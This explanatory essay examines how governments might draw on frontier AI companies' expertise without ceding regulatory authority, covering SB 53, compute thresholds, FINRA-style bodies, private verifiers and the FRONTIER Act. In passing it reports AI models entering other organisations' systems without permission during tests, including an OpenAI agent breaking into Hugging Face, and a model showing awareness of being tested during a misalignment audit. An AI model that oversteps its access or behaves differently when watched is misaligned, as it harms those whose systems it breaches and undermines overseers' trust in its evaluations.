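# Can governments use AI companies' expertise without giving them power over the rules?

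## What AI companies know that governments do not, and what counts as authority

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws and public bodies that govern the most capable AI models. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train models at or near that level. California adopted a law for these companies, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. To write or enforce such rules, officials need to know what the models can do and whether their safeguards work. Most of the people who know this are employees of the companies the rules bind.

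Kim (2026) contrasts AI with the early internet in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*. A US defence agency set the internet's research agenda, federal agencies defined its protocols and universities built its foundations. Private firms built today's large models with private capital, and nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024 came from industry. Governments therefore know little about where the technology is going. Kim adds that the firms do not fully understand the technology either, since they scale up their models and then observe what emerges.

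Some people conclude that the companies must help write and run the rules, for instance through a self-regulatory organisation, a private industry body that enforces binding rules on its members under a government agency's supervision. Others want government to license private verifiers to judge the models. A third group wants public bodies to acquire the knowledge themselves and keep the power to decide. This group points to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and to CAISI, the US Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.

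### Four kinds of knowledge

Frontier developers know what their unreleased models can do, how they trained and safeguarded them, how to test them, and what is coming next. An outsider would have to learn each of these things in a different way.

A company can report in a document what an unreleased model can do. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, did this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), whose charts include three models the company had not released. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the strongest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, scored 179.4. An internal model from September had already reached 181.8, two months before Fable 5.2 came out.

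To check figures like these, an outsider needs access to the model, or at least to the tests behind the figures. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the company's argument relied substantially on unpublished internal test suites and monitoring data. METR also received answers to more than two dozen questions about the report.

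A company could write down most of the facts about how it trains and safeguards a model, such as how much computing power it used, which data and methods it chose, and which safeguards it added. The main obstacle to governments learning these facts is secrecy. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to sensitive internal data, then redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Its stated reason was that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could receive the same material without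 publishing it, so legislation could give governments much of this information. But a written description of a safeguard does not show whether it works, so someone also has to test it by attacking it on the real model.

Testing is a practical skill and the hardest of the four to put on paper. A model's score depends on the tools, instructions and number of attempts that the tester allows it. For the scores in Kaplan's charts, Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. Fable 5.2 did best of four Claude models in an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, but it also showed the most awareness that it might be under test, which makes its good result harder to trust. Someone who has run many such tests will know what to try next. A regulator can hire that person, borrow them through a secondment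 (a temporary posting from another organisation) or work alongside them. Von Knebel warns in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that such arrangements may make a regulator more dependent over time if it gains access to expertise without building its own.

Outsiders learn what is coming next in AI largely when a company chooses to tell them. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from this record that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. By the time OpenAI published the data, the change was most of a year old. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledging that the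 data gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Plans are even harder to verify than measurements. When Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next training run from November to January, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. An evaluator with standing access could check documents that record schedules and measurements. Documents can't convey a researcher's sense of which methods are about to work, which stays with the researcher and may be wrong.

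### Models that only the company uses

Information asymmetry means that the regulated company knows things relevant to a decision that the regulator does not. It is greatest for models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that released models generate public information through user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, which is missing for models that only employees use. An internal model may also be riskier than its public counterpart, because companies often run internal versions that comply with any request and may give them write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs.

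Anthropic's own models show how much AI development can happen out of public view. The company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and its researchers were using such models to speed up their work. In a document published with a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put the acceleration in its progress at 1.7 times. METR's figure was 1.9 times because it counted newer models that were not yet public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small compared with the uncertainty (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8), but nobody could have calculated the higher figure from public data. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),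 the evaluators agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Kwon and Casper read SB 53 and the RAISE Act as covering internal use and requiring quarterly summaries. However, key terms such as "extensively" are undefined, the summaries omit the underlying test data, and neither law provides for independent verification. A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, data and the model itself, but they would already have to know which company to investigate, and enforcement would begin only when a system went to outside users. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, since oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. In some other industries, the law already gives regulators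 this kind of information. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. METR's evaluators had comparable access at Anthropic for eleven weeks, but at the company's invitation.

### A legal threshold at 10^26 operations

Lawmakers also need to define which models count as frontier models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26. This measure is attractive because it is simple. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on how to measure what the model can do.

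In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than this, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The disclosure surprised people who follow the subject closely. In a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a commenter who makes such estimates lowered his earlier figure of 3 × 10^26 operations for one generation of Claude Opus models. He also noted that "most" allows exceptions, and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed the threshold.

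A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs is not legally a frontier model, so the duties on frontier models do not apply to it, however capable it is. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports McCandlish as saying that reliance on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Regulators also cannot tell from public information which side of the threshold a model falls on, because laboratories generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. The threshold also loses its meaning as training methods improve. Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26. METR's findings support this view, since its evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic.

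One remedy is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 operations since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that this could burden smaller developers. He put the proposed cutoff about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure implied that most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the proposed cutoff. Sacks may still be right about small firms, but only the developers could supply the figure he was arguing about.

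The other remedy is to regulate models by what they can do in tests. This would track the danger more closely, but the regulator would need access to the model and people able to test it, rather than just a single reported number.

### From advice to authority

Regulatory power has several steps: advising, drafting, testing, certifying, deciding and enforcing. A decision on whether a company may release a new model involves all of them. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a possible US law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the law would include independent safety testing and government authority to block unsafe models. Suppose such a law forbids the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

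First, the company's scientists can act as advisers, telling the agency which dangerous skills the next model may have and which experiments would reveal them. To do this, the scientists need to know what unreleased models can do and what is coming. The agency is free to ignore their advice.

Whoever drafts a rule must define "substantial help" by specifying which tests to run, what score passes, and whether the safeguards are on or off. That requires knowing what the tests can measure and how much a score depends on the tester's effort. A draft binds nobody until a legislature or agency adopts it. But if the drafter sets the pass mark too leniently, an official who does not understand the tests will not notice, and the drafter's choice will decide many later cases once the rule is adopted.

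Testers need access to the model, including a version without safeguards, and the skill to draw out what it can do. They might find, for example, that novices with the model completed more of the necessary steps than novices without it, but such a finding is still advice.

A certifier states that the model meets the standard, and so must know both the rule and whether the tests were thorough. The certifier is an adviser if the agency may review the basis for the certificate and refuse release, but makes the decision if the law automatically permits release once the certificate is issued.

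The official who decides whether to allow or block the release must know how far to trust the findings. The official must also judge how much risk the public should bear for the model's benefits, a judgment that technical expertise informs but cannot settle.

Enforcement begins after a model is released. Inspectors have to find out whether the model on sale is the one the testers examined and whether its safeguards are still in place. They need the company's records, the legal power to demand them, and the power to impose penalties.

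A person stops advising and starts deciding when their act has legal consequences without anyone else's independent choice. Formal authority is the legal right to make such a binding decision. De facto authority is effective control of a decision by someone without that right, usually because the formal decider cannot check their advice. An agency that has no testers of its own and approves every model based on the company's safety report has formal authority over releases but little effective control. Frequent agreement with a company does not by itself prove that the company controls the decision. METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk from Anthropic's July models, but it had seen a private version of the company's report and much other internal data, and could have disagreed. Whether a decider has effective control depends on whether they could have discovered that the advice was wrong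 and then refused it.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Industry participation is therefore not capture in itself, and they regard some of it as inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators visibility and technical expertise. In early 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom then worked at a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured US AI policy. Their main fear was weak rules or none, whereas the classic theory expects incumbents to seek strict rules that keep rivals out. The experts also named 14 different goals that regulation should serve, which shows why capture is hard to diagnose.

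A company can capture a regulator without lying. Von Knebel describes information capture, in which firms overwhelm a regulator with complex material or share only a selected part of what they know. But an information gap alone does not establish capture, as the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 shows. Anthropic supported the bill, and the threshold missed most of Anthropic's own 2026 models, which legislators could not have foreseen from public data. However, Anthropic had called the number a starting point, and it later asked for a lower one that it expects to burden it more than most of its competitors. De facto authority does not amount to capture either. If nobody can check a company's advice, the advice may still be good, and the public then gets a good decision that its officials did not really control.

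## Industry-run rules under government supervision

In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued on American television that governments should leave the regulation of AI to the companies that build it. Hetzner, in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, paraphrased him as saying that nobody outside the industry knew the technology well enough to set reasonable limits for it. Schmidt expected premature government rules to be too restrictive, and he preferred the leading companies to agree not to race to the bottom.

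The companies that understand a risk best also profit from taking it, so even if Schmidt was right about who had the knowledge, that alone does not justify letting those people decide the rules. The 2026 proposals keep his premise but add a government supervisor. Most copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that US brokerage firms fund. FINRA writes and enforces rules for those firms, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the most detailed plan for an AI version, notes that Congress has used similar self-regulatory organisations (SROs) for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

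### The case for insiders

An SRO would let the developers' own experts write rules while their knowledge is fresh. It could also revise those rules faster than a federal agency, which normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments. CAISI describes frontier testing as work that needs quick turnaround and constantly changing methods. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites this description to argue for an AI SRO. A year earlier, however, the newspaper had attacked SROs as unaccountable private bodies with powers that belong in government.

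An SRO could also pay enough to keep its staff. Thomas puts the benchmark salary for a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

Competition also makes it hard for any company to be careful alone, because a developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* quotes Anthropic giving this reason when it dropped a safety guarantee for new models. That supports binding every developer at once, which a government agency could also do. Thomas's reason for involving the developers themselves is that any rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one member will usually want it enforced against its rivals.

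He argues that an industry body might be more independent of politicians than a public one. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss the board of a private non-profit. That protects the rules from a change of government, but not from the companies.

### The interventions of June and July 2026

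In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic temporarily disabled both. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules or protocol. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to restrict its GPT-5.6 model at launch to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July, after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies considered the government's moves excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

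Advocates of an SRO take these weeks as proof that officials lack the technical depth to regulate AI directly. The events clearly show that the government had no procedure, but they are weaker evidence that it misjudged the danger, since the main sources for that claim are two companies with products to sell. Later incidents also make the officials' fear of AI hacking look less naive. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

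The government caused some of its own lack of expertise. The administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Turning away people with company experience protects the administration's independence but deprives it of knowledge it needs, whereas an industry-run body would have that knowledge but less independence.

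### How a supervised body would work

Thomas's plan would start with a law requiring any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations to join the self-regulatory organization (SRO). One such model would be enough, so Anthropic would have to join even if many Claude models fell below the threshold. The supervising agency would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. Thomas gives the agency this job because the SRO's existing members could draw the boundary to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules without a vote. Companies that deploy open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would answer directly to the agency.

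The members would elect the industry governors on the SRO's board, so that in the long run no company has a seat of its own. Independent governors, who have no material business relationship with a member, would outnumber them by two or three. FINRA's board, by Thomas's count, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. If all 22 vote, ten industry governors who vote together need only two public governors for a majority. The choice of independent governors therefore matters a great deal, and Thomas's proposal would give the companies considerable influence over it. A new independent governor would need majority support from the sitting industry governors as well as from the independent ones. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would also let the industry governors reject anyone they expected to be strict. The supervisor could veto a weak candidate, but the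 veto would not get a strict one elected.

The earlier example was a rule against models that give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The SRO's technical staff would draft this rule and choose its tests and pass mark in committees that include engineers on loan from member companies. The board would approve the draft and send it to the supervisor. The rule could take effect only with the supervisor's approval, partly because US law limits what government may delegate to private bodies.

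The supervisor could also ask the SRO for a rule on a given topic by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas's proposal combines two existing powers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the grid's SRO to propose a standard but cannot impose consequences for a poor one, while the SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the bodies it supervises. To stop a politicised supervisor from taking over the drafting, he would limit its edits to the SRO's assigned subjects, require it to give reasons, and let courts review disputes.

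Thomas relies heavily on this threat because he expects that an SRO under no pressure would write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop. But the companies will fear the supervisor's rule only if the supervisor could write a competent one. To meet this need, Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI's model testers rather than the SEC, which knows SROs well but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances. So even the most developed case for industry-run rules depends on the government having its own experts. Without them, the SRO's drafters would decide the rules in practice, even if the supervisor had formal authority.

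Enforcement would work mainly through inspections. Examiners, separate from the staff who design the tests, would audit a developer's choice of data, its training and its monitoring after release. Models, including those used only by the developer's employees, would have to pass safety tests before use. This would close the gap in state law that Kwon and Casper identified. If a company disputed a finding, the SRO would first try to agree on a remedy. The company could appeal a formal ruling to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The supervisor could also punish developers directly, and punish the SRO for failing to enforce. The SRO would still have large powers for a private body. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that expulsion from FINRA can shut a firm out of the securities industry, and that an AI equivalent could decide whether a company may sell its product.

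Thomas proposes funding this through a levy on the companies that supply computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate, and the supervisor would approve the budget. Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO to sign off on a safety test. Officers would then have to consider their professional reputation as well as their employer's wishes.

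### Where the other proposals differ

Thomas first proposed an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) in April 2026. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the structure in June, calling it a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. OpenAI published its own plan that month in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and Anthropic published a framework too. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a personal proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Within days Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body under the SEC. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that the heads of the three leading companies agree on outside testing but not on whether the government should have the final say.

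| Proposal | Who runs it | Before a release | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | SRO with an independent majority | Compulsory tests | The SRO, subject to appeal |
| Hassabis | Standards body with an independent majority | Voluntary review at first | Nobody at first, later the standards body |
| Google | FARO with independent and industry directors | Company attests that it followed its own framework | Not spelled out |
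| Treasury, as Claims Journal reports | Independent body under the SEC | Undecided | Undecided |
| OpenAI | CAISI | Compulsory tests, once CAISI has the capacity | The developer |
| Anthropic, as Axios reports | Federal agency | Independent tests | The agency, from the start |

Hassabis would have developers share models with the standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies. Industry would provide most of the money. Kahn reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it thoughtful, and David Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation.

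Google's version would begin with less demanding audits. Once a year, professional auditors would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could fix problems before they finalised the report, and only the FARO would receive it. Google expects audits of substance later, once the FARO has standards to audit against. Walker (2026), announcing the paper in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the audits voluntary.

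Google's plan also limits the new body to national-security dangers and leaves chatbots, jobs and copyright to existing or amended law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* therefore objects that the company is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem. There is a reasonable case for this limit, since a specialist in biological weapons has no special insight into copyright. But setting the limit is a political choice, and knowing how to test a model does not qualify anyone to make it.

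The Treasury plan, as Bloomberg described it in July, would have given Silicon Valley and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards. Officials had not decided how to fund the body or what tests it would require.

OpenAI's plan is unusual in giving a public body, CAISI, the expertise while leaving the decision with the company. CAISI would test the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but it could not approve or block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. OpenAI also writes that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. That position is in some tension with its plan, under which the government's testers can only advise.

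Anthropic takes the opposite position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that has the power, from the day it opens, to block an unsafe model. The people who know most about frontier models disagree about who should control the models' release, so their expertise cannot settle the question.

### The White House accord

The administration's next step was much looser than any of these plans. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Each company promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes. The company would monitor its models for dangerous capabilities during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack into other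 systems. An internal team would check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator would assess them independently. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*. Because it has no supervisor or penalties, it has little in common with FINRA and is close to the agreement among key players that Schmidt wanted in 2023.

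Bessent's public position had also moved. A week before the signing, he said that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In October he argued that executives who want limits should slow down by themselves, without the government (HotNews.ro, *Secretarul Trezoreriei SUA îi compară pe șefii din AI cu Hannibal Lecter*). Liability is a fair worry with any scheme of official approval, because a company could point to its certificate after an accident. A law can address this by stating that approval does not excuse harm, and OpenAI's plan already rejects blanket protection from liability.

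Critics saw the accord as a way to avoid regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* notes that it doesn't mention government oversight, and quotes the AI analyst Gary Marcus, who read it as the companies agreeing not to be regulated. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues against relying on self-regulation alone in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favorable, calling the framework a positive step in many ways but saying it leaves questions open.

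So far the accord has produced mainly deadlines. On December 3, officials met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House then announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have their board committees meet.

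Bessent has cited OpenAI's decision to delay a model as a sign that the companies are cooperating. OpenAI delayed it after internal tests raised doubts about whether it followed users' instructions. The delay is a good sign, but OpenAI found the problem itself and chose to act on it. The outside layers matter most when a company finds a problem and wants to release the model anyway.

### Objections and FINRA's record

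The most common objection to an AI self-regulatory organization is that the companies would pay their own examiner. FINRA took in $1.62 billion of operating revenue in 2024, of which $958.8 million, about 59 percent, was regulatory revenue from member firms, according to Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*. The newsletter calls for public funding instead. Thomas replies that appropriations from Congress are unstable, and that a levy on computing power would give no single developer much leverage. FINRA's income shows that industry funding can support a large regulator, but judging whether that funding makes it lenient would require looking at its enforcement.

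That record is poor in places. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that qualified based on public information. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, which have an interest in finding fault with brokers, but FINRA's non-use of the power for a year still needs explaining.

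According to Tech Trenches, Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University, reviewed every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. He found that FINRA had sanctioned 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered offering of securities. He called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure. Good behaviour alone is unlikely to explain the absence of such sanctions, because these deals are central to investment banking and the period includes the financial crisis. But the SEC may have pursued bankers itself, so the absence does not prove that misconduct went unpunished.

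These findings count against the general claim that good design prevents capture. FINRA has a public majority on its board and a supervisor that can rewrite its rules, yet its critics still find little enforcement where firms are most powerful. It isn't obvious that rivalry between members would fix this, as Thomas hopes, since investment banks also compete fiercely. A company gains from enforcement of a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself, but no member has that motive when a rule would burden all of them about equally. An AI SRO would have few members to watch, which would make neglect easier to notice, but its work would also depend more on each of them.

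Another objection is that the companies would help write the tests their own models must pass. Hassabis would at first develop the tests in consultation with them, and only later build "held-out" tests, which developers have not seen. The delay matters because a developer that knows the questions can tune a model to pass them without making it safer. Tech Trenches calls for held-out tests from the first day. The defence of consultation is that the companies have the expertise, and a body that refused to consult them might write worse tests. The body can use that expertise and still keep its tests secret if the companies explain which dangers to look for and how a test might fail, while its own staff write the final questions. This requires skilled permanent staff, which both Thomas and Tech Trenches call for.

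In Kahn's column, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts the practical argument for starting with voluntary reviews, but he wants a precise roadmap to compulsory ones, along with independent audits.

Critics also fear that the rules would keep out new competitors, because a compliance team costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. Tech Trenches cites a contested 2010 estimate that federal regulation costs firms with fewer than 20 staff $10,585 per employee, and firms with more than 500 staff $7,755. For now, there are two good answers. Thomas says that a company able to train a frontier model can afford to take part, and Hassabis would exempt every company below the frontier.

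A capability threshold may not exempt smaller companies for long, because reaching a given capability takes less and less computation. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that pretraining efficiency roughly triples every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 10^25 in two years. The threshold would then cover ever smaller companies unless someone kept raising it, and large developers could gain from leaving it where it is. Thomas's plan handles this better than Hassabis's, since it lets the supervisor, rather than the industry-funded body, decide whether to raise the threshold.

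Thomas concedes that an SRO is not strictly necessary. Congress could let a government regulator hire outside the civil-service pay scale, fund it through a levy, exempt it from the usual rulemaking timetable and put industry experts on its technical committees. But he argues that Congress has repeatedly given SROs all of this and has never done so for a direct regulator. OpenAI's plan could partly address this by giving CAISI hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the federal semiconductor programme, and creating temporary government posts for AI researchers. How much this would help depends on how many engineers would accept a public salary below $1 million. In the Tech Trenches article, a working engineer says they would take the job.

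## Private verifiers and insurers in place of an expert agency

A self-regulatory organisation gets its expertise from the companies it regulates. Another option is to buy expertise from firms that belong to neither the developers nor the state. The government would decide how safe a model must be, and these firms would design and run the tests. Some people would instead rely on courts and insurers, which make unsafe behaviour expensive without an official having to approve a test.

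### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, developed the main version of this idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) finds two faults in current AI rules. First, companies and industry-led standards bodies decide how much risk is acceptable, with little input from government. Second, AI testing has no settled science like the one behind drug trials, so governments cannot specify which tests a developer must run. They leave the details to industry, which gives industry even more say over acceptable risk.

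In a regulatory market, government first sets an outcome. For example, it might require that a model make building a biological weapon no easier for a non-state group than existing non-AI methods do. Government then licenses several private firms to pursue that outcome. Hadfield calls them regulatory service providers, while recent American bills call them independent verification organisations (IVOs). The law requires each developer to hire one. The verifier turns the outcome into technical requirements, designs the tests and checks that its clients meet the requirements. A developer in good standing with its verifier is in good standing with the government, and a developer without a verifier faces penalties. Government keeps checking the verifiers and can suspend or revoke the licence of any whose methods fail to deliver the outcome.

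FINRA has a monopoly over brokerage firms, and the SEC approves its rules one by one. Hadfield instead wants verifiers to compete, because she thinks the testing methods still have to be invented and a firm that hopes to win clients has a reason to invest in them. For-profit verifiers could also raise venture capital, which would help them pay for scarce engineers. Competition also makes the government's threat to revoke a verifier's licence believable, since developers could move to another verifier.

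Officials would need to know less to oversee private verifiers than to write the tests themselves. A government can count the accidents of self-driving cars without understanding their software, and it can judge a verifier of those cars by the same count. This works when failures are frequent and visible. Nobody can judge a verifier of biological risks by counting attacks, because the purpose is to prevent the first one. Officials would have to judge the tests themselves, which takes much of the expertise they wanted the verifiers to supply. They could partly make up for lacking that expertise by having two verifiers test the same model and investigating any disagreement.

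Hadfield accepts that verifiers will want to please their clients, but she argues that a verifier loses its entire business if it loses its licence, and that its rivals have a reason to expose false claims. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely than with a public regulator and may be less likely. But this depends on officials noticing when a verifier is lax, and Hadfield writes that the integrity of the whole model rests on government's capacity to regulate the verifiers. She would also create a confidential national registry where developers disclose how they trained their most advanced models, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. Reading these disclosures would build expertise among the registry's government staff. A regulatory market therefore needs government experts, as Thomas's SRO does, though perhaps fewer of them.

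### Certification in exchange for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) also proposes competing private bodies but makes participation voluntary. A developer that opts in must meet the safety standards its chosen body publishes and pass an audit each year. In return, when a customer misuses its model, the developer is protected from tort liability (the legal duty to compensate people for injury or damaged property). The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

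Ball's plan also would not protect a developer from lawsuits over harm from its own use of a model. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. The breach began in an internal test with a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license the private bodies, audit them and revoke their licences for negligence. Its members would include the heads of agencies that know AI well and people chosen by Congress and the president. To limit political interference, Ball would not give the commission broad power to make rules. The private bodies would therefore set the safety goal as well as the tests, whereas Hadfield would have government set the goal. Ball accepts that lawmakers could set specific targets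 later, once they have data on real harms.

To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, Ball would tie their protection to its licence. If the commission revoked the licence, every developer that body had certified would lose protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. It may be too blunt for an industry this small. If most frontier developers shared one certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might prefer to overlook a failure.

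Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, turned his plan into model legislation. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how states responded. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met standards set by a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut enacted a pilot that spring that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. A certificate will help a company in court but not shield it entirely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

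Connecticut's version is the safer experiment because a verifier's mistake does not by itself defeat an injured person's claim, but it also offers companies less in return for taking part. The governor signed the law that contains the pilot. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it, warning that it could fragment regulation.

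### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when it deploys the model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows it. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would have to be verified by an independent verification organization (IVO).

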